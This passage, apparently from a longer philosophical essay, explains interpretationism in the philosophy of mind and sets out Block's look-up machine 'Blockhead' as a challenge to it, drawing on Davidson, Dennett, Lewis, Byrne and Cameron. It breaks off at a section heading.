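# Interpretationism, Blockhead and the charge of collapse into common-sense functionalism

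## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

Interpretationism is the view in the philosophy of mind that having a belief, desire or other thought consists at least partly in being such that a suitably placed expert would ascribe it to you. Its best-known defenders are Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett. A well-known obstacle to the view is Blockhead, an imagined machine that behaves in every situation as a thinker would but finds each response in a table written in advance. David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson use Blockhead to pose a dilemma. An expert who judges only from outside will take Blockhead for a thinker, which seems wrong. An expert who looks inside and denies that Blockhead thinks seems to rely on some other theory of mind, probably common-sense functionalism, which defines mental states by the causal roles that our everyday understanding of the mind gives them. In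 that case the expert's judgment adds nothing to the account, and interpretationism collapses into the other theory.

### Judging minds from outside

People find out what others think by watching and listening to them, without examining their brains. Cameron (2013), in *Aliens, Dreams and Strange Machines*, points out that children learn words such as "want" and "hope" from adults who apply them to people behaving in certain ways in certain surroundings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism*, it is a short step from saying that behaviour warrants us in ascribing a belief to saying that believing consists in behaviour. Interpretationists place a judge between behaviour and belief, holding that a thinker is whatever a judge would rightly interpret as one.

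Interpretationists need the word "rightly" because real judges make mistakes. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block (1981) describes a program of about two hundred lines, written by Joseph Weizenbaum, that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words. If the user typed a sentence containing "father", the program replied with one of its stock lines about fathers. Weizenbaum's secretary wanted to talk to it in private and asked him to leave the room. Whether a program thinks can hardly depend on how gullible its users are. Interpretationists therefore appeal to an expert interpreter, an idealised judge who reasons perfectly from much fuller evidence, which can include what the subject would do in situations that never arise.

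Two systems can behave alike but work very differently inside, a deeper difficulty that better evidence about behaviour does not remove. Block asks us to imagine Martians whose behaviour nobody can tell from ours. We trade with them, publish in their journals and enjoy their films. Psychologists from both planets then find that the underlying mechanisms differ, as if two teams of engineers had made different design choices throughout. One team might have built a machine that stores information in English and reasons with complicated rules, while the other built one that first translates everything into an artificial language, which takes effort but allows simpler rules. Block calls it "crude human chauvinism" to conclude from such differences that the Martians have no intelligence.

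So far, internal differences seem not to matter. But Block also thinks that a machine working from a stored table of responses has "the intelligence of a toaster", however well it talks. If both verdicts are right, some internal differences matter and others do not, and someone who judges only by behaviour cannot tell which are which.

### Intentional states

The thoughts at issue are what philosophers call intentional states, which are mental states that are about something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* gives the example of Ava, who believes that Lionel Jospin is a Socialist. The content of her state is that Jospin is a Socialist, and her attitude to that content is belief. She could instead have feared or hoped that he is. An intentional state can be about something the person has never seen, as Ava's may be, or something that does not exist, as when someone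 admires Sherlock Holmes.

The word "intentional" is misleading because in ordinary English it means "done on purpose". The philosophical term comes from the Latin *tendere*, with the idea of a mind aimed at a target, and isn't specifically about acting on purpose. An intention to go shopping is an intentional state, but so is the belief that the shops have shut.

Contents can also be fine-grained. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" name the same planet, but Ava may believe that Hesperus is shining without believing that Phosphorus is, because she does not know that both names refer to one planet. An interpreter has to capture how she thinks of things as well as which things she is thinking about, which is one reason interpretation takes so much evidence.

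Much of the literature on Blockhead uses "intelligent" where one might expect "thinking". Block uses the word to mean roughly "having thought or reason", not in the sense in which one person is more intelligent than another.

Someone can grant that a system has beliefs and desires and still deny that it feels anything, unless they hold that only conscious things can have beliefs. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson (2007), in *Four Challenges to Functionalism*, therefore leave feeling aside when they discuss Blockhead. They also focus on intelligence because it has no special feel and seems to consist in a capacity to solve problems, so a theory based on behaviour ought to explain it best. Failing to explain intelligence would damage such a theory more than failing to explain pain.

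### Four families of theory

An amplifier is anything that takes in a signal and puts out a correspondingly bigger one. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson use the example because an amplifier is defined by what it does, whether it uses valves or transistors. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts mouse traps, which are also defined by what they do, with diamonds. Cubic zirconia could be just as hard and clear as a diamond, but it wouldn't be one because it is made of the wrong material. Theories of mind differ over where thinkers fall between these extremes, and it helps to order them by how much their defenders require of a thinker's internal workings.

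- Behaviourists hold that having a mental state is a matter of behaving, or being disposed to behave, in certain ways in certain circumstances.
- Input-output functionalists hold that only the overall link between stimulation and behaviour matters, provided that its causes lie mostly inside the system.
- Functionalists who ask for richer inner roles hold that a mental state is the kind of state it is because of its causal relations to stimulation, behaviour and other mental states.
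- Theorists who name a material hold that a mind requires a particular stuff, which identity theorists take to be brain tissue and dualists an immaterial substance.

The behaviourism relevant here is analytical behaviourism, a doctrine about what mental words mean. On this view, to use an example from Braddon-Mitchell's *Behaviourism, analytic* (1998), when we say that Janet wants ice cream, we mean only that she will tend, all things being equal, to look for some. "Behaviourism" also covers some doctrines about how to do psychology, such as the rule that psychologists should study behaviour and leave inner processes alone.

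The problem is the phrase "all things being equal". As Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach pointed out, Janet will reach for the cone only if she recognises it as ice cream and doesn't suspect that someone has filled it with axle grease as a joke. She must also have no stronger desire, such as to avoid owing someone a favour. A behaviourist therefore has to mention her other beliefs and desires to specify the behaviour that goes with this one, even though the analysis was supposed to eliminate them.

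Braddon-Mitchell regards another objection as the most telling. We ordinarily think that Brad behaves jealously because he feels jealous, not because he is rehearsing for a play. If his jealousy just is his tendency to behave that way, it cannot also cause that tendency, since nothing causes itself.

Hilary Putnam added imaginary actors, some of whom feel pain but have no disposition to show it, while others feel none but have every disposition to wince and groan. Block accepts that these cases refute behaviourism about pain, but notes that they do not carry over well to intelligence. An intelligent being can pretend to lack intelligence, but it is much harder to see how a being with none could pretend, perfectly and without limit, to have it. The old objections therefore do not refute the claim that a capacity for intelligent behaviour is *enough* for intelligence, and Block designed his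 machine to attack that claim.

Input-output functionalism fixes part of the problem. It holds that mental states are real inner causes, but that all that matters about them psychologically is the behaviour they do or would produce. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson illustrate the difference from behaviourism with Jane, a woman whose normal-seeming behaviour is controlled by distant puppeteers. A behaviourist who has given up on translation and holds only that beings alike in behaviour are alike in mind might credit Jane with a mind like ours. An input-output functionalist would not, because the causes of her behaviour are outside her. The requirement that the causes be internal is very weak, because it leaves open how they work.

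Functionalists of the richer kind require more. They usually compare a mental state to a part of an engine rather than to an amplifier. In an example from Block's *What Is Functionalism?* (2007), a carburettor is whatever mixes petrol and air and sends the mixture to the ignition chamber, which in turn does something else. Stating that role requires mentioning another part of the engine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives a simplified account of pain as the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to produce the belief that something is wrong with the body, a desire for relief, anxiety and, unless a stronger desire interferes, wincing or moaning. Two systems could match in all their behaviour while only one of them had inner states connected in this way. The account leaves open what the states are made of, so silicon Martians can be in pain.

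Identity theorists also settle that question. They identify each type of mental state with a type of neural state, which seems to mean that no creature with a brain unlike ours could share our beliefs, whatever its behaviour and inner organisation.

### Testing a claim about concepts

The dispute between these families is over a conceptual claim about what it is to be a thinker, rather than a claim about what thinkers happen to be like. Imaginary cases can refute the first kind of claim but not the second. Suppose that every creature with a kidney also has a heart. An imaginary animal with a kidney and no heart does not refute this, because the claim is about the animals that exist. But if someone claimed that having a kidney is sufficient for having a heart by the very nature of the two ideas, that one imaginary animal would be enough to refute the claim.

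Philosophers test theories of mind in the same way. The behaviourist claim that Putnam's example of the actors did not refute is that anything with the right behavioural capacities is intelligent. This claim covers every possible case, so a single possible system with those capacities and no intelligence would refute it, even if nobody could build the system. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson compare this to Twin Earth, Putnam's imaginary planet where the watery stuff is not water. If we can make clear sense of such a planet, being watery and being water are different things, whether or not anyone could travel there.

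A critic can also refute a theory without having a better one. Block imagines a definition of life that implies, though no one has noticed, that paper clips are alive. Anyone can reject that definition because paper clips are not alive, even without knowing how to define life. Block applies the same reasoning to intelligence and admits that he cannot say much about what intelligence really is.

The method has weak points. The description of a case may hide an incoherence, so that we only seem to imagine it. More often, people dispute the verdict. We have no experience of Twin Earth or of anything like Blockhead, and a defender of the threatened theory can argue that we should put little trust in our reactions to such remote cases. A case that everyone can imagine but about which people disagree is much weaker evidence against a theory than the paper clips example.

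### Cameron's yes-or-no question

Christina Cameron, who defends interpretationism in her Cambridge doctoral thesis, sorts philosophers of mind by their answer to one question: must a being have some particular sort of internal organisation to count as a thinker? "Internal" means internal to whatever does the thinking, which could be a computer in another building, linked by radio to a robot's body. The question is about the concept of thought. Someone who believes that the laws of nature permit only one kind of mechanism to produce a thinker's behaviour still answers no, so long as the mechanism is no part of what we mean, or ought to mean, by thought. A philosopher who builds the mechanism into the concept answers yes, even if behaviour turns out to be an infallible sign of the mechanism.

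Dualists and identity theorists answer yes, and so do functionalists who care about how inner states are connected. Cameron's chief modern example is Jerry Fodor, who held that a mind needs inner representations in a "language of thought". She also lists John Searle, who held that mental phenomena can be complete without producing any behaviour.

Block also belongs on this side, although his requirement is unusual. He says that behaviour produced in certain ways is not intelligent, but he does not say which processes a thinker must have. He can therefore deny that the look-up machine is intelligent while accepting that the Martians are. His requirement is still an internal condition, since nobody could check whether something meets it without knowing how it works inside. He adds that his machine lacks a "richness" of processing that intelligence requires, which hints at a positive condition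 he does not state.

Behaviourists answer no. Input-output functionalists nearly do, since they care where the causes of behaviour are but not how they are organised. Alan Turing takes this side too. He proposed that a machine able to pass for human in a typed conversation should count as intelligent whatever was going on inside it, though he thought an intelligent machine might fail the test. Ludwig Wittgenstein found it natural to suppose that no process in the brain corresponds to thinking. The interpretationists Davidson and Dennett also answer no. Davidson holds that a fully informed interpreter could learn everything there is to learn about a speaker's beliefs. Dennett holds that whether a system believes something depends only on whether the belief figures in the most predictive interpretation of that system.

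Cameron gives several reasons for joining them, though she regards none as conclusive. One, concerning knowledge, is that if thinking does not depend on any particular inner organisation, no discovery about the brain could show that nobody thinks. Paul and Patricia Churchland have argued that neuroscience may find nothing in the brain that corresponds to our talk of beliefs and desires, in which case beliefs and desires do not exist. Defenders of everyday psychology usually reply that it predicts behaviour too well to be badly wrong. Cameron thinks this reply concedes too much, because it still makes the existence of beliefs depend on a laboratory result, however unlikely an unfavourable result may be.

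Another reason is a story about chauvinism. Explorers land on a planet called Analog and gradually learn to talk, trade and make friends with its inhabitants, the Analogoids. Then a scientist looks inside an Analogoid's equivalent of a head and finds no regularity there that matches its behaviour. Cameron argues that, on a materialist version of the yes answer, the explorers would have to conclude that they had never communicated with anyone, and perhaps that they need not honour their trade agreements. She finds this implausible and unfair. The story is a strong objection to theories on which a thinker must resemble us inside, but a weaker one to Block, who could accept any number of strange mechanisms and still reject a table of stored replies.

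Those who answer no must therefore decide what to make of such a table, and they disagree. Cameron accepts that Block's machine would be a thinker and tries to discredit the intuition that it would not. Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees with Block that the machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour rather than to the processes behind it.

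## Interpretationism and its expert interpreter

Davidson and Dennett both leave the question of what someone thinks to an interpreter who does not examine the subject's internal workings. Whether she could tell Blockhead from a thinker depends on how she reaches her conclusions and what she is allowed to know beforehand.

### Jones and his umbrella

Jones sees dark clouds through the window and picks up his umbrella on the way out. Anyone watching him would say that he wants to stay dry and believes that it is going to rain and that the umbrella will help. An interpreter infers these states, which nobody has seen, from Jones's surroundings and behaviour, usually without noticing that she is doing so.

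She can begin with the principle of charity, the assumption that Jones believes what is true, or at least what she takes to be true. There are dark clouds in plain view and his eyes are open, so she can infer that he believes there are dark clouds. The course notes *Instrumentalism and Interpretationism* give two reasons for starting there: beliefs ought to match the world, and an interpreter has to start somewhere and is herself a good example of a believer.

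Under the related principle of humanity, the interpreter assumes that Jones believes what she would believe in his situation. This gives a different result from the principle of charity when his situation is misleading. Suppose the dark sky outside his window is a painted backdrop on a film set, and she has seen the back of it. If she applies charity crudely, she will take Jones to believe that he is looking at paint, and then she cannot explain the umbrella. If she applies humanity, she will take him to believe that rain is coming.

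To connect his beliefs to his behaviour, she also has to assume that Jones reasons practically, meaning that he does what would satisfy his desires if his beliefs were true. Most people want to stay dry, so she ascribes that desire to him until she has evidence against it. She also expects his beliefs to change as they should. If he believes that rain will stop the cricket and then sees rain, he should conclude that there will be no cricket. If he sets off for the cricket ground anyway, she has to revise her interpretation, perhaps by supposing that he has arranged to meet a friend there. Nobody reasons perfectly, and philosophers disagree about how irrational a believer can be.

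Different combinations of belief and desire can explain the same action. Let *v* be the value to Jones of staying dry, *c* the disutility of carrying an umbrella, and *p* his degree of belief that it will rain. Taking the umbrella gives him *v* − *c* whatever the weather, and leaving it gives him an expected (1 − *p*)*v*, so taking it is better exactly when *pv* > *c*. Jones might therefore take it because he is nearly certain of rain and mildly dislikes getting wet, or because he thinks rain unlikely but dreads getting wet. To decide between these explanations, the interpreter has to look at what else he does. If he also cancels a picnic, he probably expects rain. If he carries the umbrella under blue skies, dread is the better guess. She tests a whole system of beliefs and desires against much of his behaviour, and ascribes any one belief only as part of that system.

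### Dennett's intentional stance

Dennett builds his account of belief on this everyday procedure. In *True Believers* (1981), he compares three ways of predicting what something will do. Someone taking the physical stance works from the thing's physical make-up and the laws of nature, the way a cook predicts what will happen to a pot left on the burner. Someone taking the design stance assumes the thing will work as its designer intended. That is how we know when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, though the method fails if someone pumps the clock full of liquid helium.

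The third way is the intentional stance. You treat the thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its place in the world and its purpose, and predict that it will pursue its goals based on its beliefs.

Under Dennett's rules, the interpreter ascribes belief in all the truths that bear on the subject's interests and that its experience has made available. She therefore credits Jones with a belief about the clouds, but not with one about the ratio of spectacle-wearers to trouser-wearers in the room he has just left, although he could have counted. False beliefs need a special explanation, which will itself consist mostly of true beliefs. For example, a man who wrongly believes that there is a snake on the barstool rightly believes that he is in a bar and that he seems to see a snake. For desires, the interpreter starts from a familiar list that includes survival,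 food, comfort and the absence of pain, and adds desires for whatever the subject believes will serve them. Speech lets her ascribe far more specific desires, such as one for a two-egg mushroom omelette and a half bottle of chilled white Burgundy, which she could hardly ascribe to a creature that could not ask for them. Throughout, she starts by assuming perfect rationality and lowers the standard as the evidence requires.

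Dennett's self-described "perverse claim" is that being a believer is nothing more than being a system whose behaviour this strategy reliably predicts. This seems to count too many things as believers. One could suppose that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, and correctly predict that it will not move. Dennett excludes the lectern because we already knew it would not move, so the beliefs and desires add no predictive power. But he is willing to grant a thermostat a handful of very thin beliefs, and he sees only differences of degree between it and us.

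Robert Nozick objected that if a believer is whatever we find it useful to treat as one, cleverer observers might not count us as believers at all. He imagined Martians who can predict everything we do from physics alone. Dennett replies that the Martians would miss something real. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, they can predict every movement of his fingers and vocal cords, but indefinitely many other movements would have had the same effect on the market. Only someone who thinks of him as placing an order can see what these movements have in common.

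Dennett then imagines a Martian and a human competing to make predictions. Both observe Mrs Gardner answer the telephone, repeat that the caller is coming home within the hour with the boss, and ask for a bottle of wine. The human predicts that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle in it. The Martian has to calculate every junction and near-collision on the way, and the human's success looks like magic to the Martian. Dennett concludes that people can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but that whether it would succeed is an objective fact. If two interpretations of a self-deceiving person work equally well, there may be no fact about exactly what that person believes.

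Dennett's interpreter knows the subject's surroundings, history and behaviour, and can ascribe beliefs to it without first finding representations inside it. In Dennett's order of explanation, we first discover that the strategy works on something and then try to interpret some of its inner states as representations.

Dennett uses the word "interpretationism" for a more relativistic view, on which asking whether someone has a belief is like asking whether he has style or talent. The answer, on this view, depends on what the questioner is interested in. Dennett accepts only the view's claim that seeing beliefs requires a point of view. The interpretationism that Blockhead threatens is not relative in this way, because on that version anyone who disagrees with the expert is mistaken.

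### Davidson's radical interpreter

So far the interpreter has understood Jones's language. Davidson asks how she could interpret Jones if she did not understand a word he said. His model was W. V. Quine's "radical translation", in which a linguist has to translate a wholly unknown language.

Suppose that Jones speaks only German and says "es regnet" as he opens his umbrella. The interpreter could guess what the sentence means if she knew that he was expressing the belief that it is raining, and she could tell what he believes if she knew what the sentence means, but she knows neither. According to Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas, in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, Davidson thought that she could escape this circle by holding one factor steady. She can know that Jones holds the sentence true without knowing which truth he takes it to express. She then applies charity by assuming that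 Jones, who is standing in the rain, believes that it is raining. If he and his neighbours hold the sentence true when it rains and not otherwise, she has some reason to think it means that it is raining.

In *Davidson, first-person authority, and the evidence for semantics*, Gross describes the interpreter's goal as a theory of truth for the speaker's whole language, supported by evidence about which sentences he holds true, or would prefer to be true, in which circumstances. Such a theory would imply, for example, that "es regnet", spoken by Jones at a certain time, is true if and only if it is raining near him at that time. Because the theory has to derive the truth conditions of whole sentences from their parts, each guess about a word affects what the interpreter must say about every other sentence containing it.

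The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* divides charity into coherence, which means finding the speaker's beliefs logically consistent, and correspondence, which means finding them largely true of the world around him. Charity matters more here than it did when Jones spoke English. Without it, the interpreter could defend any theory of what his words mean, however bizarre, by giving him equally bizarre beliefs. She could take "es regnet" to mean that the moon is full if she also said that Jones mistakes rain for a full moon.

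Davidson also draws conclusions about belief itself from the constraints on a successful radical interpreter. As *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* explains, he infers from these constraints that anyone who ascribes beliefs correctly must be sensitive to norms of coherence and rationality.

The radical interpreter's evidence thus consists of events around the speaker, what he utters and which sentences he holds true, and includes nothing about his brain. In *Interpretivism*, whose title is the other common name for the view, Byrne objects that even this may be too much, because holding a sentence true is already an attitude to it. If Davidson thinks that meanings must be publicly available, so that anyone could recover them from movements and sounds, he is no more entitled to start from sentences held true than from beliefs about rain. Byrne lets him start from sentences held true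 for the sake of argument.

It is also unclear how strong Davidson meant his claim to be. In 1990 he wrote that observable behaviour entirely determines meaning. In 1994 he said he had never argued that every language is open to radical interpretation, only that radical interpretation of natural languages is possible. Byrne thinks this remark conflicts with some of Davidson's other writings. A merely empirical claim about human languages would be a poor basis for Davidson's argument that most of our beliefs must be true, since there he imagines how an interpreter who knew everything about the world would interpret us.

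### Lewis's question about Karl

David Lewis also describes a radical interpreter, but for a different purpose. In *Radical Interpretation* (1974), he asks us to imagine working out what a man called Karl believes, desires and means from only the physical facts about him. These include every movement he makes, all the light and sound that reach him, the masses and charges of his particles, his physical history, and the causal relations between all these things. They can also include the fact that Karl has some inner states or other that stand in a given pattern of causes and effects. Lewis's interpreter therefore has a complete physical description of Karl's insides.

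Lewis asks "how do the facts determine these facts?", that is, how the physical facts about Karl fix the mental ones. He is not interested in how anyone could find out Karl's beliefs. He calls the "mighty knower" who reasons from the physical facts to the mental ones an optional way of dramatising the problem. Byrne concludes that Lewis is certainly not an interpretationist.

The account depends entirely on the principles that the mighty knower would follow. Lewis takes them from what he calls our general theory of persons, a mass of common-sense platitudes about how beliefs and desires relate to evidence, to behaviour and to one another. Of his six principles, two make charity and practical reasoning more exact, and four concern Karl's language.

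- **Charity.** There must be some single method of learning from evidence that leads from our evidence to roughly our beliefs, and from Karl's evidence to roughly the beliefs we ascribe to him. Similarly, some common set of basic values must lead from our beliefs to roughly our desires and from his beliefs to roughly his. This is close to the principle of humanity, because it allows Karl to be wrong where his evidence is misleading.
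- **Rationalisation.** Of the things Karl could do at a given time, what he actually does must have the highest expected value, or tie for it, given the beliefs and desires we ascribe. The umbrella sum is a simple case.
- **Truthfulness.** If we say that a sentence of Karl's means that a lion is present, we should also find that he wants not to utter it unless there is a lion, that he expects the same of others, and so on.

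The remaining principles connect Karl's sentences with his beliefs and require his language to have a reasonably simple grammar. Lewis prefers to determine Karl's beliefs and desires first, treating speech as one more kind of behaviour to explain, and then work out what his words mean. He thinks Davidson's method puts too much weight on language and too little on the rest of what people do. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) admits that he stated the problem too individualistically, as if Karl were the only being of his kind.

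A reader could thus remove the mighty knower from Lewis's paper without changing his theory. Interpretationists cannot remove their expert, because they hold that her verdict has something to do with whether Jones believes that it will rain.

### Prediction and the expert's verdict

Instrumentalists hold that there is nothing more to beliefs and desires than their role in prediction. On their view, Jones believes that rain is coming if that belief belongs to the system of beliefs and desires that best predicts what he does. The course notes describe interpretationism as basically instrumentalism with explicit mention of a perfect user of the predictive theory. Interpretationists include this expert interpreter because they think nobody can write down in full what it is rational to think and do, so prediction depends on an ability instead of a finished set of rules.

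Instrumentalists and interpretationists would ascribe the same belief to Jones, since the expert would ascribe the belief that best predicts his behaviour. But an instrumentalist can explain the ascription by its predictive success alone, while an interpretationist adds that the expert's verdict helps to make it true.

Either way, according to the notes, Jones's beliefs are those that perfect users with all the relevant information would ascribe to him. They stay the same if his neighbours are bad judges or if he has no neighbours. This answer is meant to meet the objection that it might seem odd for his beliefs to depend on someone else's skill at predicting him.

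Instrumentalists who give up the claim that ascriptions of belief are true become fictionalists, who regard beliefs as convenient fictions. People similarly predict how bodies will move from their centres of gravity, although, according to the notes, there is really no such object. Dennett has sometimes sounded like a fictionalist. Fodor and Lepore, in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, cite a 1987 article in which he describes an emerging consensus that strictly speaking there are no beliefs, although in practice we cannot do without talking of them. Elsewhere he resists this reading. In *Real Patterns*, he quotes a passage distinguishing his view from useful falsehoods, such as treating the Earth and the Moon as single points when calculating the pull between them. According to the passage, he insists that someone who ascribes beliefs to an agent picks out a pattern that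 is really there. That fits what he says about the stockbroker. He also claims that believing something consists in its figuring in the best interpretation of you, which puts him close to interpretationism, where both Byrne and Cameron place him.

### Byrne's test

Byrne turns the view into a testable claim. According to the interpretationist, for any subject *x* and proposition *p*, *x* believes that *p* if and only if an ideal interpreter with the appropriate information, if there were one, would be disposed to ascribe that belief to *x*. Byrne adds that the interpretationist must take this to be knowable without observation, like a truth about the concept of belief.

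The claim is that Jones believes that it will rain if and only if the expert would say that Jones believes it. To refute this, a critic needs a possible case in which the expert misses a belief or ascribes one that the subject does not have.

The claim would be trivial if the expert already knew all of Jones's beliefs, since anyone could agree that Jones believes whatever such an expert would say he believes. Byrne therefore does not let her start with any knowledge of Jones's beliefs and desires, or of his actions under descriptions that presuppose them. She may know that his hand closed round an umbrella handle, but not that he was getting ready for rain. Byrne is willing in principle to let her know facts about his internal workings too, although Dennett and Davidson think she can do without them.

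The expert interpreter differs from theory to theory. Byrne calls Dennett's the Homely Interpreter. She uses the methods we all use, whatever they are, but never misapplies them, gets tired or makes mistakes about facts that do not involve the mind. She also knows about sweating, blinking or reddening ears if people regard them as evidence, and Byrne allows her hidden cameras that film the subject from every angle. Davidson's expert is the Radical Interpreter, who starts like a scientist in an utterly strange country and works from bare data, such as the fact that a certain system produced the inscription "es regnet" when it was raining.

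The Homely Interpreter has to see her subject. Byrne compares her to someone who judges a painting by ordinary standards of taste and could not tell whether it was beautiful from a list of where its patches of colour lie. The Radical Interpreter needs only her data, so she could work in a laboratory without ever meeting Jones.

### Believers whom the expert would miss

Because the Homely Interpreter has to watch believers, Byrne can invent some whose beliefs she can't discover that way. One gives off rays that confuse any interpreter who comes near. His beliefs are not necessarily those she would ascribe to him if he stopped giving off the rays, because his beliefs might then be different. The laws of nature in his world may make certain of his beliefs produce the rays, so that he would have to lose those beliefs for the rays to stop. Or he may believe, on good evidence, that he produces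 rays, and he would lose that belief if he did not produce them.

Another of Byrne's believers is invisible, or too small for any microscope to show, or so large that nobody can see more than a small part of him. An interpreter with extraordinary senses could find him, but if interpreters can have such senses, so can believers. Byrne then describes a believer who would notice any observer and who rightly believes that nobody is interpreting him. He would stop believing this as soon as an interpreter arrived, so no Homely Interpreter could ever discover the belief.

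Crispin Wright's "provisional equations" offer a way round this last case. The interpretationist would claim only that, if an interpreter were at work, the subject's beliefs at that time would match her verdicts. The believer with sharp senses is then no longer a counterexample, because he would have changed his mind. But the revised claim does not cover people who are not being watched, as most people are not most of the time, and it does not help with the confusing rays. None of these cases affects the Radical Interpreter if she can work from data alone.

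Byrne's next case is much more ordinary and affects both interpreters. You are walking alone through a forest and glimpse a rabbit in tall grass. You have seen many rabbits, so you give no sign of having noticed this one, and by the end of the walk you have forgotten it. You certainly believed for a moment that there was a rabbit ahead. An interpreter who knows everything you did on the walk has no reason to ascribe this belief, because you would have behaved exactly the same way if you had missed the rabbit. She may even deny that you had the belief if you later say sincerely that you saw no rabbits.

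Looking inside your head may not help the interpreter either. Suppose she finds the image of a rabbit on your retina and even, in Byrne's joking example, a light-bulb marked "rabbit" shining in your brain. She would still have to investigate further to know that this goes with believing that there is a rabbit. An interpretationist who made that connection true by definition would have defined beliefs as inner light-bulbs and would no longer need an interpreter.

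The rabbit affects only what you would have done. If you had met a rabbit hunter a moment later, and you were helpful and disliked rabbits, you would have told him where to look. So to get your belief right, an expert must know what you would have done in situations that never arose. The same problem would arise if Jones glanced at the clouds on a day when he had no plans to go out.

Byrne thinks this requirement ruins the view. The expert cannot be told what you would have believed if you had met the hunter, because her evidence would then include facts about your beliefs. She has to know what movements and sounds you would have made in a vast range of circumstances. Nobody who interprets a friend or a foreign tribe has knowledge like that. Byrne admits that he cannot find a clear argument for interpretationism in Dennett or Davidson, but he says any such argument would have to start from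 what ordinary people or anthropologists do, and an expert who knows how you would have behaved in all those circumstances is no longer an idealised version of either.

Cameron's answer stays closer to ordinary practice. In her version, someone is interpretable as having a thought if there is enough evidence for it in his actual situation, or would have been in at least one suitable situation that did not arise. A walk on which you meet the hunter would be such a situation, and an interpreter there would need only the usual evidence. Her answer therefore depends heavily on which situations count as suitable. If the hunter pointed and shouted "rabbit!", you would come to believe there was a rabbit whether or not you had noticed it earlier, so that meeting could not count. But Cameron's expert still relies on facts about what the subject would do, as does every version that can handle the rabbit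 case.

Byrne also objects that the Homely Interpreter has to understand what her subjects say, but giving her their language at the start would presuppose facts about what they mean. There is also no guarantee that an idealised English speaker who moved to China could learn Chinese by everyday methods of interpretation. The Radical Interpreter has methods designed for this task, but Byrne finds no good argument that they must succeed with every speaker, including those who say very little.

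Curry (2021), in *Interpretivism without judgement-dependence*, replies that interpretationists need not claim that anyone could find out everything people believe. In Curry's version, to believe something is to be aptly interpretable as believing it, whether or not a judge could discover the belief. This greatly weakens objections based on cases where the expert misses something, but the interpretationist must then explain what makes an interpretation apt without appealing to what an ideal judge would find out.

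Byrne himself considers weaker versions of interpretationism. One says that the expert may miss some beliefs, but that any she ascribes are real. But even an obvious ascription can be wrong. Someone who looks at a cup, says that there is a cup and reaches for it when the tea is ready may believe that the cup is a clever illusion and be hiding that belief. To rule that out, the expert again has to know what he would do in other circumstances.

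As a last resort, interpretationists can claim only that anything an ideal interpreter would judge to be a thinker is a thinker, whatever its particular thoughts. Byrne compares this claim to Turing's test. He believes that nobody has a convincing counterexample to it, but suspects that its appeal rests on a bad argument. Blockhead matters more to this claim than to the other versions of interpretationism.

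### Gullible judges and chauvinist judges

Block objects that Turing's test makes thinking depend on human judges, who can go wrong in two ways. They can be gullible, like the secretary who wanted to talk to Weizenbaum's program in private. They can also be too discriminating, since a good judge might recognise an intelligent machine by its "machinish style" and reject it for not being human. One could instead ask the judge whether the machine is as intelligent as an average person, but Block replies that this would define intelligence by judgments about intelligence, and that a judge prejudiced against machinish thinking would still reject the machine.

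Interpretationists can accept this circularity because they are not offering a definition meant to teach the concept of belief to someone who lacks it. The word "belief" may appear on both sides of their claim, provided that the expert does not start out knowing what, if anything, the subject believes.

An idealised judge is harder to fool with simple tricks. Weizenbaum's program fooled people in short conversations because they did not test it. An expert who knows how it would reply to any remark will see that it repeats its stock lines about fathers whenever someone uses the word "father". She will conclude that she can predict its replies no better by ascribing beliefs to it than by using its list of key words. The rabbit case is already a reason to give the expert this knowledge.

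Chauvinism is harder to avoid, because the Homely Interpreter applies our ordinary methods without error, including any bias they have against strange minds. A Radical Interpreter does better, since a theorist can choose her rules and leave the bias out. But Byrne notes that she is still an idealised human being, which seems to imply that humans could interpret the language of any possible believer. Davidson argues for that consequence.

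Block tries another way to avoid using fallible judges. He supposes, though he doubts it is possible, that someone has defined a "sensible" series of replies without relying on anyone's opinion. He then requires an intelligent system to be able to reply sensibly to anything anyone might say to it, so the result doesn't depend on the questioner's ingenuity. These conditions are generous to anyone who judges minds by behaviour, and Block designed his machine to meet them.

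## Blockhead and what it is meant to show

Block fully described his look-up machine in 1981. Claude Shannon and John McCarthy had proposed a similar machine in 1956, and Stephen White later thought of one independently. The name "Blockhead" comes from Frank Jackson, according to Pautz and Stoljar's *Introduction* to a volume on Block's work.

### The string-searching machine

Block imagines an hour-long typed conversation in which a judge and the machine take turns typing one sentence. Typing speed and the number of keys are limited, so only a finite number of strings of sentences could fit into the hour. A large and clever team goes through them all and keeps what Block calls the sensible strings, those that read as a conversation in which the second party makes sense. The team can apply this test loosely, since a nonsensical reply is sensible if the judge has just asked for nonsense. To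 keep the replies convincing, the programmers might write them all for one character. Block suggests his Aunt Bertha, whose nephew has brought her to a room with a teletype to answer silly questions.

The team records the sensible strings on tape, and the machine uses them as follows.

1. The judge types a sentence, A.
2. The machine finds all the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
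3. The judge types another sentence, C.
4. The machine finds all the strings that begin with A, B and C, picks one at random and types its fourth sentence.

This continues until the hour is up. The machine always finds a string to continue with, because the team kept every sensible one. It only matches what the judge has typed against what is on the tape.

A second version uses a tree instead of a list. In *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*, Block imagines programmers who write down everything the judge could type first, with one reply to each. Under each reply they write everything the judge could type next in the time left, again with one reply to each, and so on. If the judge asks the aunt, now called Bubbles, to explain general relativity, the stored reply might be "Ask my nephew, he's the professor." If the judge then types a row of x's and y's, she might reply that her nephew had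 warned her about weird messages. Every conversation is a path down the tree, and the machine only has to keep track of where it is.

### A table small enough to write out

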